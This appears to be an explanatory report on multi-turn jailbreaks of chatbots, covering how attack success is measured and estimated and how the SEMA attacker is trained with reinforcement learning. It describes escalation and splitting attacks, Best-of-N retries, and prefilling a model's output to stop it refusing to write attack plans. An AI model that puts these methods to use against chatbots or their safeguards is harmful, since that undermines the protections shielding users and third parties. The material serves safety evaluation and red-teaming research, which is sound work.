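# Multi-turn jailbreaks written by trained attacker models, and what one-turn safety tests miss

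## What a multi-turn jailbreak is and how its success is counted

A jailbreak is an input that gets a chatbot to give harmful help that its developer trained it to refuse. A multi-turn jailbreak spreads that input over several turns, each consisting of a user message and the chatbot's reply. The early messages may look harmless, but they build a context in which the chatbot answers a later message that it would have refused at the start. People first wrote these attacks by hand. Researchers then automated them with language models that followed human-written strategies, and since 2025 they have used reinforcement learning to train models that develop their own. Many papers on these attacks claim that single-message safety tests understate the risk.

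### Safety training and refusal

A chatbot begins as a language model trained to continue text, much of it from the web and some of it harmful. Further training turns the model into an assistant that follows instructions, and safety training teaches it which ones to refuse. The simplest method trains the model to imitate a set of examples, most of them ordinary requests with ordinary answers and the rest harmful requests with refusals. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, used 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 refusals. Two of their three models then refused more than 90% of harmful requests, and the smallest refused more than 75%. Many developers also use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's preferences between answers to train the model to give safer ones.

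The same models also began to refuse more than 20% of harmless requests that sounded alarming, such as how to kill a process in Python. Lu and colleagues' explanation is that training a model to refuse one prompt raises the chance that it refuses another, roughly in proportion to how similarly the two prompts affect the model's parameters. Presumably, then, safety training does little to make a model refuse a harmful conversation that resembles nothing in the safety training data.

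Current open models seldom comply with harmful requests made directly. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) gave eight of them 200 such requests in plain English. Three models never complied, and the worst, Llama-3.3-70B, complied with 13%. Training after the base stage contributes more to this in some model families than in others. On one set of red-teaming prompts (prompts written to provoke unsafe answers), the failure rate of Llama 3.1 fell from 19.8% in the base model to 0.8% in the chat version, while the rate for the newer Qwen3.5 was already 1.5% in the base model.

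A rule that sorts requests into "comply" and "refuse" has a known weakness because the user controls how the request looks. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) gives an example from OpenAI's o3 model, which fully answered a technical question about setting off a firework material but refused a slightly more suspicious wording that asked for the same information. For GPT-5, OpenAI therefore changed the training reward to the product of a helpfulness score and a safety score, so a plainly unsafe answer earns nothing however helpful it is. A model trained this way often gives a partial, high-level answer, which a jailbreak test will misclassify if it only checks for the words of a refusal.

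### Attacker, victim and judge

Research on jailbreaks describes an attack through three roles. The attacker model writes the messages. The victim model is the chatbot under test. The judge, which may be a program or another language model, decides whether a reply counts as a successful jailbreak. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SEMA*, a paper on training attacker models, write the process down in a form that covers nearly every attack discussed here. With slightly different letters, let $R$ be the forbidden request, $q_t$ the attacker's message at turn $t$, $r_t$ the victim's reply, and $T$ the last turn. The history before turn $t$ is the list of earlier messages and replies, $H_{t-1} = (q_1, r_1, \dots, q_{t-1}, r_{t-1})$. Then

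$$q_t \sim A(\cdot \mid R, H_{t-1}), \qquad r_t \sim V(\cdot \mid H_{t-1}, q_t), \qquad s = J(R, r_T) \in \{0, 1\}.$$

In the first expression, the attacker $A$ samples its next message from a distribution that depends on the request $R$ and the conversation so far. In the second, the victim $V$ samples its reply from a distribution that depends on every message up to and including the attacker's newest one. The victim receives only the attacker's messages, never $R$ itself. In the third, the judge $J$ compares the last reply with the original request and returns 1 for success or 0 for failure. A one-turn jailbreak is the case $T = 1$.

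A static attacker writes all of $q_1, \dots, q_T$ from $R$ alone, before the conversation begins. An interactive attacker reads each reply before it writes the next message. Some interactive attackers also consult a judge during the conversation and use its verdicts to decide when to rephrase, go back or stop. The attacker usually has no access to the victim's internals. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a framework for comparing multi-turn attacks under equal conditions, assumes that the attacker sees only the text of the replies and does not know the victim's parameters, hidden instructions or safety filters.

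The judge needs the request $R$ as well as the final reply $r_T$ because a conversation can drift away from $R$. After five turns, the victim may willingly answer a question about the ethics of $R$ instead of $R$ itself. This is called intent drift, and a judge that saw only the reply, or checked only for a refusal, could count it as a success.

*SoK*, a systematic review of multi-turn jailbreaks (Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, 2026), counts an attack as successful if a judge's score reaches a set threshold at any turn within the budget, not only at the last reply. The budget is the number of turns, retries, restarts and victim replies that an attack may use. For the same conversations and the same judge, the any-turn rule gives a success rate at least as high as scoring only the last reply, since every last-reply success also satisfies it. *SoK* also includes attacks that the notation above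 leaves out, such as those that divide a request among separate conversations and combine the answers afterwards, so that no single history $H$ contains the whole attack.

### Attack success rate

The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of forbidden requests for which the judge counts the attack as successful. Both models sample their text at random, so a second attempt at the same request may end differently from the first. ASR@N accounts for this by measuring the share of forbidden requests for which at least one of N separate attempts succeeds. ASR@1 is the success rate with a single attempt per request.

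Suppose an attacker makes three attempts at each of five requests.

| Request | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 | Any success? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | fails | succeeds | fails | yes |
| B | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds | yes |
| C | fails | fails | fails | no |
| D | fails | fails | succeeds | yes |
| E | succeeds | fails | succeeds | yes |

The attacker succeeds on the first attempt only for requests B and E, so ASR@1 is 2/5, or 40%. ASR@3 counts a request as broken if any of its three attempts worked, which gives 4/5, or 80%, for the same attacker and victim.

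Knowing either ASR@1 or ASR@10 is not enough to calculate the other. If an attacker has an ASR@1 of 20% and every attempt at every request has the same independent chance of success, ASR@10 is $1 - 0.8^{10}$, about 89%. If the attacker instead always succeeds on a fifth of the requests and never on the rest, ASR@10 is still 20%. Real attacks fall somewhere between these two cases, and finding out where requires repeated attempts.

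Published headline numbers use a mix of these conventions. Pavlova, Brinkman and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Red Teaming with GOAT*, report 97% against Llama 3.1. That figure is an ASR@10. The attacker held ten conversations of up to five turns for each request, and one unsafe reply anywhere in any of them counted as a success. This measures something different from an ASR@1 that scores only the last reply. Results also depend on the judge, since two judges can disagree about the same reply.

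### The forbidden requests

Two public lists supply most of the requests. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) introduced one of them, AdvBench, with 500 harmful instructions; later work, including that of Feng and colleagues, uses 520. They cover profanity, threats, misinformation, discrimination, cybercrime and dangerous or illegal advice. Most developers had already trained their models to refuse such requests. When given 388 of them directly, the 2023 version of GPT-4 complied with 8% and Claude 2 with none. Pavlova and colleagues note that the list favours topics that models of the time commonly refused, and that later benchmarks filtered it for requests that more clearly break the rules. AdvBench is therefore a fair test of whether a model keeps refusing, but a poor measure of how serious the harm would be if the model complied.

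Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, built their list more deliberately. They condensed the usage policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection AI into one summary and used it as a guide for writing 510 harmful behaviours by hand. The subjects are cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons and drugs, copyright violations, misinformation, harassment, other illegal activities, and a remainder called general harm. Of the 510, 200 are "standard": a single self-contained sentence, modelled on lists such as AdvBench. The others ask for copyrighted text, or come with a supporting document or an image. The authors also set part of the list aside for tuning attacks and defences, and 159 of the standard requests remain in the part meant for testing. These 159 are what Feng and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both use. (Neuwinger and colleagues used all 200.)

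Mazeika and colleagues worried that a chatbot's answer might add nothing to what a search engine finds in a few minutes. They relied on the requests with documents and images to avoid this, and researchers who keep only the standard requests drop those. A high ASR on the 159 standard requests therefore shows that the model stopped refusing, but is much weaker evidence that its help was useful. With only 159 requests, each one changes the ASR by about 0.6 percentage points, so a two-point lead over a rival attack amounts to three or four requests.

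### Attacks that follow human-written strategies

The simplest automated attacks are scripts. *Red Queen* (Jiang, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) uses 40 scenarios in which the user claims to be preventing a harm that someone else is planning. A language model wrote the scenarios from a template the researchers had designed. The researchers then inserted each of 1,400 harmful actions into every scenario, which gave 56,000 ready-made conversations. Another script, Jigsaw Puzzle, splits the forbidden request into pieces and sends them over several turns.

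In template-driven systems, people write the strategy into a language model's instructions, and the model writes new messages for each request. Crescendo, from *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024), starts with a harmless question about the general subject and escalates in small steps, each referring to the victim's last reply. *Chain of Attack* (2024) measures how close each reply is in meaning to the forbidden request, and keeps, rewrites or takes back messages accordingly. *Foot-In-The-Door* (2025) prepares a series of requests, each slightly worse than the last, and adds an intermediate request when the victim refuses.

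GOAT gives its attacker seven known one-turn techniques. Before each message, the attacker assesses how the conversation is going and picks one technique or a combination. ActorAttack (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2024, *LLMs know their vulnerabilities*), later renamed ActorBreaker, approaches the forbidden subject through people, books or movements connected with it. Its attacker drafts the entire conversation from predictions of the victim's replies, with optional revision during the real conversation. X-Teaming (Rahman, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) has separate components for planning the attack, writing the messages, scoring each reply, and rewriting a message when the score drops.

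Researchers soon routinely criticised their predecessors' attacks for depending on human strategies. Ren and colleagues objected that fixed strategies and hand-picked starting examples made earlier attacks too similar. Rahman and colleagues then found ActorAttack's plans too similar. On a scale that measures how far apart texts are in meaning, its plans averaged 0.278, while X-Teaming's averaged 0.702. Feng and colleagues criticise the whole family, including X-Teaming. They argue that scripts take expert labour and do not scale, that templates confine the search to tactics their designers thought of, and that many of the systems also depend on commercial models and on repeated contact with the victim for every attack. An attacker limited to known tactics is poorly suited to a test meant to find weaknesses that nobody has noticed.

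The complaint is reasonable but not decisive. Pavlova and colleagues see GOAT's menu as an advantage, because a tester can add a newly discovered technique by describing it in plain language, without retraining. Zhang and colleagues found that repeated random sampling from one fixed strategy can do about as well as complex methods for inventing new strategies, provided that the model writing the messages is strong and the system allocates its retries sensibly. Testers also want to cover the victim's actual weaknesses, and variety among plans is only a proxy for that.

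### Reinforcement learning and GRPO

An attacker model can instead learn from its own successes and failures through reinforcement learning. The model being trained is called the policy, and it assigns probabilities to possible outputs given an input. A rollout is one complete attempt sampled from the policy. For a static attacker, a rollout is a list of messages, while for an interactive attacker it is a conversation that includes the victim's replies. The reward is a number that measures how well the rollout went, such as a judge's score for the victim's last reply. Training makes the choices in high-reward rollouts more probable and those in low-reward rollouts less probable. The victim usually stays fixed during training.

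A raw reward is hard to interpret by itself. A score of 0.4 is excellent on a request that the victim nearly always refuses and poor on an easy one. Older methods train a second model, often about as large as the first, to predict what reward to expect. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on teaching a model to solve mathematics problems, introduced a cheaper substitute called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The policy makes a group of attempts at the same problem, and each attempt receives a score relative to its group, known as its advantage:

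$$\text{advantage}_i = \frac{\text{reward}_i - \text{mean of the group's rewards}}{\text{standard deviation of the group's rewards}}.$$

Suppose an attacker tries one forbidden request four times and receives rewards of 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The mean is 0.3 and the standard deviation about 0.35, so the first attempt gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each of the others about −0.6. The update then makes the first attempt more likely and the others less likely. GRPO also limits how much a single update can change the policy, and penalises the policy for moving too far from a reference copy of itself.

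Under GRPO's formula, if the victim refuses all four attempts and every reward is zero, no reward differs from the mean and the attacker learns nothing from that request. A victim that always refuses is therefore a poor training target, at least at first. In its basic form, GRPO applies one advantage to the whole output, so a harmless opening message and the message that drew out the forbidden answer receive the same credit. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a variant that scores each step of a solution separately. Deciding how much each turn contributed to the outcome is called credit assignment, and it gets harder as conversations get longer.

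## What can be shown about one-turn tests without an experiment

Part of the case against one-turn tests can be made without data. A one-turn attack is a conversation that stops after its first turn, so an attacker who can hold a longer conversation can also use any one-turn attack. Feng and colleagues rely on this reasoning in the SEMA paper when they call single-turn jailbreaks a special case of multi-turn ones. The reasoning is sound, but it concerns the best possible attacks, which no benchmark measures.

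### The subset argument

Fix a list of forbidden requests, a victim and a judge. Let $S(A)$ be the success rate of attacker $A$, and let $\mathcal{C}_T$ be the set of all attackers that use at most $T$ turns. Every member of $\mathcal{C}_1$ also belongs to $\mathcal{C}_T$, and the maximum over a set cannot be smaller than the maximum over a part of it:

$$\mathcal{C}_1 \subseteq \mathcal{C}_T \quad\Rightarrow\quad \max_{A \in \mathcal{C}_1} S(A) \;\le\; \max_{A \in \mathcal{C}_T} S(A).$$

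So the best attack with up to $T$ turns succeeds at least as often as the best one-turn attack. This conclusion depends on several assumptions that a real comparison can easily violate.

The attacker must be free to stop early if the judge reads only the last reply. Suppose such a test requires exactly five turns. An attacker that succeeds at turn 1 then has to keep the victim complying for four more turns, and may fail. This problem doesn't arise if the judge counts a success at any turn, because later messages can't undo an earlier success.

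The victim and the judge must also stay the same, including the victim's hidden instructions, its sampling settings and any filter that monitors the conversation.

Finally, the multi-turn attacker's budget must be at least as large as the one-turn attacker's. With ten victim replies, a multi-turn attacker can hold two five-turn conversations or make ten separate one-turn attempts, so it can do anything a one-turn attacker with ten replies can. An attacker limited to a single five-turn conversation could well do worse than one with ten one-turn attempts. A larger sample would not fix such a mismatch, which *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) likens to comparing two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one.

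Even when every premise holds, we cannot infer the size of the gap. It would be zero if an attacker could pack every successful conversation into one message that worked equally well. *M2S* (2025) describes a method for converting multi-turn jailbreaks written by people into single messages, which were as successful as the originals and in several cases more successful. This is consistent with the subset argument because the original conversations were not the best possible ones. One reason to expect some gap is that a real conversation contains the victim's own replies, which a single message can only imitate, but experiments are needed to measure how much this matters.

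### Benchmarks test particular attacks

A benchmark measures only the success rates of the attacks someone ran, and a strong one-turn attack can beat a weak multi-turn one. In the SEMA paper's comparison on AdvBench, the one-turn attacker ADV-LLM, a model trained to write a suffix for the forbidden request, averaged 46.2% over three victim models. Seven older multi-turn attacks, including Crescendo, GOAT and X-Teaming, averaged between 10.4% and 39.9%. SEMA's own multi-turn attacker averaged 80.1%. Without that last result, a reader might have concluded that extra turns do not help.

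The average also doesn't show that the results reverse between target models. ADV-LLM succeeded on more than 60% of requests against each of the two small open models, but on only 6.7% against GPT-4.1-mini, where all seven multi-turn attacks had higher success rates.

Training may not find a better attack even when more attacks are permitted. When Feng and colleagues raised the limit on SEMA's attacker from seven turns to ten, it performed worse, although it could still use every attack of up to seven turns. They suspect that the attacker, a model with 3 billion parameters, was too weak to write ten good messages reliably.

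### What retries can do

Zhang and colleagues warn that a method's higher success rate may come simply from a larger search budget. A seven-turn conversation uses seven replies from the victim, so a one-turn attacker with the same budget gets seven separate attempts. At an ASR@1 of 20%, seven attempts succeed on $1 - 0.8^7$, or 79%, of requests if all are equally easy, but on only 20% if a fifth of requests succeed on every attempt and the rest never succeed. A seven-turn attack with an ASR of 60% would do worse than retrying in the first case but succeed three times as often in the second.

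For a given ASR@1, independent retries help most when every request is equally likely to succeed, and do not help at all when each request either always succeeds or always fails. *AutoAdv* (2025) reports 35% success for one turn and 86% for five. Five independent one-turn attempts would succeed on between 35% and 88% ($1 - 0.65^5$) of requests, so these two figures alone are not enough to separate the effect of conversation from the effect of trying five times.

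Retrying a request many times is itself an attack, known as Best-of-N. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) sent each forbidden request up to 10,000 times, with random changes to its characters, until one reply was harmful. Each attempt was a single message. Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 0.6% of 159 HarmBench requests when asked once in plain form. With 100 altered versions per request the figure was 41%, and with 10,000 it was 78%. When the researchers resent a message that had worked, it worked again only about 20% of the time, so luck played a large part.

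Retries help only if the attempts differ. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out that the difference has to come from randomness in the message or in the victim and its defences. Hughes and colleagues saw almost no gain from sending the unaltered request 500 times at temperature 0, a setting that removes nearly all randomness from the victim's choice of words.

Many attempts also give the judge many chances to be wrong. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000 will report at least one false success in 63% of runs of 1,000 harmless replies. Hughes and colleagues therefore checked every flagged reply by hand.

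### Estimating ASR@N from few attempts

Making thousands of attempts on every request is expensive, so researchers want to predict ASR@N from fewer attempts. If each attempt on a request succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that all $N$ attempts fail is $(1-p)^N$, which shrinks exponentially as $N$ grows. The average over a list of requests shrinks more slowly, because after many attempts most of the requests still unbroken have very small $p$. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, proved that the average failure rate falls as a power of $N$ if the distribution of $p$ follows a power law near zero and, under mild conditions, only if it does. A prediction therefore needs a model of how $p$ varies across requests, especially the hard ones.

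Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, supply such a model and call their method SABER. (The first two authors are also SEMA's.) They assume that $p$ varies from request to request according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1 with two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Its density is proportional to $p^{\alpha-1}(1-p)^{\beta-1}$ and its mean, which equals ASR@1, is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. Averaging $(1-p)^N$ over this distribution gives

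$$1 - \text{ASR@}N = \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)\,\Gamma(\beta+N)}{\Gamma(\beta)\,\Gamma(\alpha+\beta+N)} \approx \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha},$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to numbers that are not whole. At large $N$ the exponent $\alpha$ decides how fast failures disappear. A small $\alpha$ means many requests with $p$ near zero, and so slow progress. (One passage in the paper has this the wrong way round, but the formula is clear.) The following lists all have an ASR@1 of 20%:

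| How $p$ varies over the requests | ASR@7 | ASR@100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every request has $p = 0.2$ | 79% | almost 100% |
| Beta with $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 4$ | 64% | 96% |
| Beta with $\alpha = 0.2$, $\beta = 0.8$ | 42% | 66% |
| A fifth always yield, the rest never | 20% | 20% |

To use SABER, a tester makes $n$ attempts on every request, counts the successes, and finds the $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that make those counts most probable. The most accurate version then starts from the measured ASR@n and uses only $\alpha$ to extrapolate:

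$$\text{ASR@}N \approx 1 - (1 - \text{ASR@}n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

Feng and colleagues estimated $\alpha$ against GPT-4.1-mini at 0.16 for ADV-LLM and 0.99 for Jailbreak-R1, another trained one-turn attacker. At these values, ten times as many attempts would remove about 31% of ADV-LLM's remaining failures and 90% of Jailbreak-R1's.

SABER was tested on three one-turn attackers, two victims and two judges, twelve combinations in all. The true values came from 10,000 real attempts per request. From 100 attempts per request, SABER predicted ASR@1000 with a mean error of 1.66 percentage points and a largest error of about 6. The obvious alternative, which treats each request's observed success rate as its true $p$, was off by 12.04 points because it counts any request with no success in 100 attempts as unbreakable.

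Comparing attacks at one attempt each can mislead, because their ranking can change with more attempts. In the same data, random changes to the text had a lower ASR@1 than ADV-LLM against GPT-4.1-mini, but a higher success rate by 15 attempts. The ranking of a one-turn and a multi-turn attack could reverse in the same way.

The Beta distribution is a convenient assumption, and it passed statistical checks in nine of the twelve combinations. It also implies that the model eventually complies with every request. Feng and colleagues offer an extension in which the model never complies with some fraction of requests, but a small test can hardly estimate that fraction. A request with $p = 1/10{,}000$ fails on all of 100 attempts 99% of the time, so it looks just like one that can never succeed.

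The Beta model's predictions become less accurate at larger numbers of attempts. Biroli (2026, *Escaping Alignment*) made 10,000 attempts on each of 400 AdvBench requests against two small Qwen models. When fitted to at most 100 attempts, the Beta model predicted failure rates that were typically wrong by a factor of about 1.7 for one victim and 1.9 for the other, compared with about 1.2 for Biroli's own five-parameter model. The exponent grew with $N$, so a fixed exponent makes the predicted ASR too low. SABER's predictions were also more often too low than too high in its developers' tests. Most of Biroli's attempts added noise to the victim's internal representation of the text, which an ordinary user cannot do, but a check with altered characters showed the same structure.

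Another dispute concerns very large $N$. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026) report in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* that injecting an adversarial prompt can change the growth in success from polynomial to exponential. Biroli argues that a finite list of requests can produce such a switch by itself, because once only the hardest request remains, failures fall exponentially, as they do for any single request.

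All these models assume that attempts are independent, which fits an attacker that starts over each time but not one that learns from its failed conversations.

### What a clean result proves

An attack that fails on all 159 HarmBench requests could still have a true success rate above zero. If the rate is $p$ and the trials are independent, the chance of no successes is $(1-p)^{159}$, which drops to 5% when $p$ is about 1.9%. This value of $p$ is the 95% upper bound on the success rate. For $n$ trials with no successes, the bound is approximately $3/n$. If an attack fails on all 520 AdvBench requests, the bound is 0.57%.

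A success rate of 1.9% per attempt matters if an attacker can retry. If the rate were the same for every request, at least one of 100 independent attempts would succeed for about 85% of requests. Requests written from the same few templates tend to succeed or fail together, so they provide less information than the same number of independent requests. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives an example in which a correlation of only 0.1 within groups of ten similar prompts nearly halves the effective sample size.

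More important, the bound applies only to the attack that the testers tried. Gemini 1.5 Pro refused all 159 requests when Hughes and colleagues asked each one once, plainly, but complied with 50% when they tried 10,000 altered versions of each. By the subset argument, if a one-turn attack succeeds on 30% of requests, the best multi-turn attack must succeed on at least 30%, give or take sampling error. But if the one-turn attack fails on every request, that sets no upper limit on the success rate of multi-turn attacks, or even of other one-turn attacks.

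For rare failures, clean results are weak evidence even about the attack in question. Kaur asks how far a clean run should shift someone's belief between two hypotheses, that the failure rate is $p$ and that it is half of $p$. After $n$ clean trials, the odds in favour of the higher rate shrink by the factor

$$\left(\frac{1-p}{1-p/2}\right)^n \approx e^{-np/2}.$$

| Failure rate $p$ | Chance that 520 trials are all clean | Clean trials needed to halve the odds |
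| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 138 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59% | 1,386 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 13,862 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 138,629 |

A clean AdvBench run is strong evidence against a failure rate of 1 in 100, but almost no evidence against a rate of 1 in 10,000, since a model with that rate would almost always pass. If testers can run at most 100,000 trials, no clean run can halve the odds of a failure rate below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur acknowledges that it is unknown whether the failure rate for any catastrophic kind of misuse is that low.

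The calculation changes when testers adapt to the victim's replies. An expert who sends a hundred messages, each in response to the last reply, has run only one trial. But that one trial can be strong evidence. In Kaur's illustration, a campaign would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time, so a single failed campaign shifts the odds ninefold toward the model being acceptable. If the campaign would instead break the acceptable model 85% of the time, even five failures would shift the odds by less than that. A multi-turn attacker with a very high ASR against every victim is therefore good for showing that jailbreaks exist but may be poor for distinguishing safer models from less safe ones.

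A developer who can modify the model can reduce the number of trials. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* describes building unsafe versions of the victim model, which give harmful replies more often, and using importance sampling to estimate the original model's rate from those replies. This makes it practical to estimate very small probabilities for a given input, but someone still has to think of the input.

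## Attackers trained to write the whole conversation in advance

SEMA, which averaged 80.1% on AdvBench in the comparison above, is what this report calls a static attacker, because it never sees the victim's replies. Feng and colleagues, at the University of Rochester and Microsoft Research, built it by training an ordinary open chat model. Given a forbidden request R, the trained model writes a numbered list of up to seven messages. A program then sends them to the victim one at a time, regardless of the replies, and the judge scores the last reply.

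Its training has two stages. The model first learns to write well-formed attack plans. GRPO then makes the plans more effective, using scores for the victim's last reply. Neither stage gives the model a collection of existing jailbreaks or a list of tactics. In the main version, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is both the attacker's starting model and the victim it trains against.

### Why ignore the replies

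An interactive attacker needs a good next message for every conversation that might occur. Suppose that at each turn there are 10 messages worth trying and 10 noticeably different replies the victim might give. Over three turns, a static attacker searches only $10^3$, or 1,000, possible lists of messages, but there are $(10 \times 10)^3$, or a million, possible combinations of messages and replies. Over seven turns, the numbers are $10^7$ and $10^{14}$. The real numbers are much larger, but the gap grows with the number of turns in the same way.

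The victim's replies still matter because they shape its later answers and vary from run to run. Training therefore favours plans that work across the victim's usual replies.

Writing the plan in one go has practical advantages too. GRPO can treat the whole plan as a single output with a single reward, exactly as it treats the solution to a mathematics problem. The finished attacker also doesn't need a victim in order to write its messages. Feng and colleagues' attacker wrote plans for all 159 HarmBench requests in 25 seconds on one graphics processor, while Crescendo took six minutes and X-Teaming more than two hours. (X-Teaming's official code runs its attacks one after another, which accounts for part of its time.)

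A static plan also removes one cause of intent drift. The SEMA paper argues that an attacker that reads a victim's polite deflection may follow it to a harmless topic. The same team later saw this drift when they set out to train an interactive attacker. In *SEMA-Auto*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) report that their untrained model's messages moved toward harmless requests as the conversation went on. They instead had the model write its practice conversations in advance, as SEMA does, and then converted them to interactive form.

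In principle, the best interactive attacker must do at least as well as the best static one, because a static attacker is an interactive attacker that ignores the target's replies. SEMA rests on the assumption that, in practice, training will find a better attacker by searching the smaller space of static attacks.

### Getting the model to write plans at all

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already does some of the time. Chat models with strong safety training often refuse to write jailbreak messages. Weaker models write them but don't follow the required format, so a program can't tell where one message ends and the next begins. Either way, GRPO has few usable plans to reinforce.

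Feng and colleagues solved this by using a known jailbreak trick on their own attacker model. They supplied the first few characters of its output, which were neutral formatting, and let the model continue from there. A model is much less likely to refuse when its answer has already been started. They collected ten plans this way for each of 416 requests, then trained the model to imitate all 4,160 of its own plans, which is why they call the stage self-tuning.

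They did not filter the plans or check whether any worked. In this stage, the model therefore learns to write in the right format without refusing, and it learns which attacks succeed in the second stage. Every example comes from the model itself, whereas examples chosen by people would have pulled the attacker toward those people's tactics.

The evidence that the self-tuning stage is necessary comes from one model. Without it, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct kept refusing to write attacks throughout training and learned nothing, while with it the model's reward rose steadily. A base model that refuses less might need the stage less, or only for the formatting. Llama's own safety training was an obstacle to building the attack, but it took little work to overcome. In the main version, the whole first stage took about ten minutes. Anyone who can retrain the model can do this, including anyone with a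 copy of an open model.

### A reward that falls when the conversation drifts

In the second stage, the attacker writes a group of plans for each request, 28 in the main version. A program runs every plan against the practice victim. Another language model, GPT-4.1-mini, then reads the original request and the victim's last reply and gives three scores from 0 to 10, which the program divides by 10. The reward is

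$$R_{\text{plan}} = \tfrac{1}{2} \times \text{Alignment} \times (\text{Risk} + \text{Detail}).$$

Alignment measures how directly the reply answers the forbidden request, Risk measures how harmful or rule-breaking the reply is, and Detail measures how thorough and specific it is. All three scores and the reward are between 0 and 1.

If a reply to forbidden request R scores 0.9 for alignment, 0.8 for risk and 0.6 for detail, its reward is ½ × 0.9 × (0.8 + 0.6) = 0.63. If a reply has the same risk and detail but answers some other question, with an alignment of 0.1, its reward is ½ × 0.1 × 1.4 = 0.07. Multiplying by alignment penalizes the second reply more than averaging would. A plain average of the three scores would give 0.77 for the reply that answers R and 0.50 for the one that doesn't, so an attacker could drift away from R and keep about two-thirds of its reward.

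Drift more often ends in a harmless reply. In one example from the scoring model's instructions, the request asks for a method and the reply instead explains the ethical and legal consequences. That reply scores 1 for alignment, 1 for risk and 9 for detail, which gives a reward of 0.05. Another example, a refusal that suggests lawful alternatives, scores 3, 1 and 4, which gives 0.075. The attacker's reward for leading the victim into a long lecture about R is therefore about as low as its reward for a refusal.

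Because the formula adds risk and detail, a detailed, relevant and completely harmless reply would still earn 0.5. Such replies should be rare for requests that have no harmless answer, but some requests can be met with an obviously fictional or historical text. None of the scores measures whether harmful instructions would work.

### From rewards to training

GRPO compares the plans written for the same request. For a group of four plans with rewards of 0.63, 0.50, 0.20 and 0.07, the mean is 0.35 and the standard deviation is about 0.22.

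| Plan | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage | Effect of the update |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.63 | +0.28 | +1.25 | much more likely |
| 2 | 0.50 | +0.15 | +0.67 | more likely |
| 3 | 0.20 | −0.15 | −0.67 | less likely |
| 4 | 0.07 | −0.28 | −1.25 | much less likely |

Training reinforces Plan 2 because it scored above the group average, even though a strict judge might call it a failure. The attacker can therefore improve on requests where it never fully succeeds. An all-or-nothing reward might have given all four plans a zero, leaving the attacker with nothing to learn from.

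Because of the division by the standard deviation, the advantages would be exactly the same if all four rewards were ten times smaller (0.063, 0.050, 0.020 and 0.007). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on these training methods, describes this as a bias toward questions on which nearly all attempts succeed or nearly all fail, which receive larger advantages than their small differences in reward would suggest. This puts more pressure on an attacker to improve on the hardest requests, but it also means that an arbitrary one-point difference in the scoring model's ratings can determine which of several failed plans training reinforces.

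Feng and colleagues add 1 to the reward of every plan whose messages are numbered correctly. If all four plans are well formed, every reward and the mean rise equally, so the advantages don't change. But if plan 1 alone had a numbering mistake, its total would be 0.63, against 1.50, 1.20 and 1.07 for the others, and the most effective attack in the group would get the lowest advantage. Training therefore strongly favors readable plans.

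Over the second stage, the main attacker wrote 34,944 plans. This took about eight hours on eight high-end graphics processors, plus $19 for the scoring model. A small research group, or anyone else with similar resources, could easily afford to train an attacker like this.

### What happens when the reward ignores the request

Feng and colleagues tested the reward on a smaller version of SEMA, in which both the attacker and the practice victim had 3 billion parameters. With the full reward, this attacker averaged 67.5% on AdvBench over three victims. When they retrained the attacker without the alignment score, the average fell to 50.4%, even though the victims refused less often. Because of intent drift, the victims were answering more often but addressing the forbidden request less often.

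They also tried the simplest reward, which rewarded the attacker whenever the reply contained none of the usual refusal phrases. That attacker learned to ask harmless questions, such as how to write algorithms, so the victims never refused but none of the attacks succeeded.

The drop of 17 points is large, but 50.4% remains, probably in part because the attacker's instructions already included keeping the original aim. The risk score also still favoured harmful replies over harmless ones, even without a check on which harm they served. These two experiments don't separate the effects of risk and detail, so a simpler reward might work equally well.

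The choice of scoring model mattered less. Replacing GPT-4.1-mini with the larger GPT-5.1 raised the small attacker's average on AdvBench from 67.5% to 70.3%. On HarmBench, with the same judge, the average barely changed, from 37.9% to 37.5%. If the attacker had only learned the quirks of one scoring model, its results would presumably have changed more.

A reward can reduce drift without eliminating it. One conversation printed in the SEMA paper starts from a request for instructions for making a weapon and ends with the victim model's general summary of how such weapons were once manufactured in wartime. The reply stays on the subject and has many numbered steps, but people could disagree about whether it fulfils the request.

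### How SEMA compares with other attackers

The main comparison gives each attacker one attempt per request and scores only the last reply. The success rates below are averages over three victim models, Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4.1-mini.

| Attacker | AdvBench | HarmBench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SEMA | 80.1% | 75.0% |
| ADV-LLM (one turn) | 46.2% | 55.1% |
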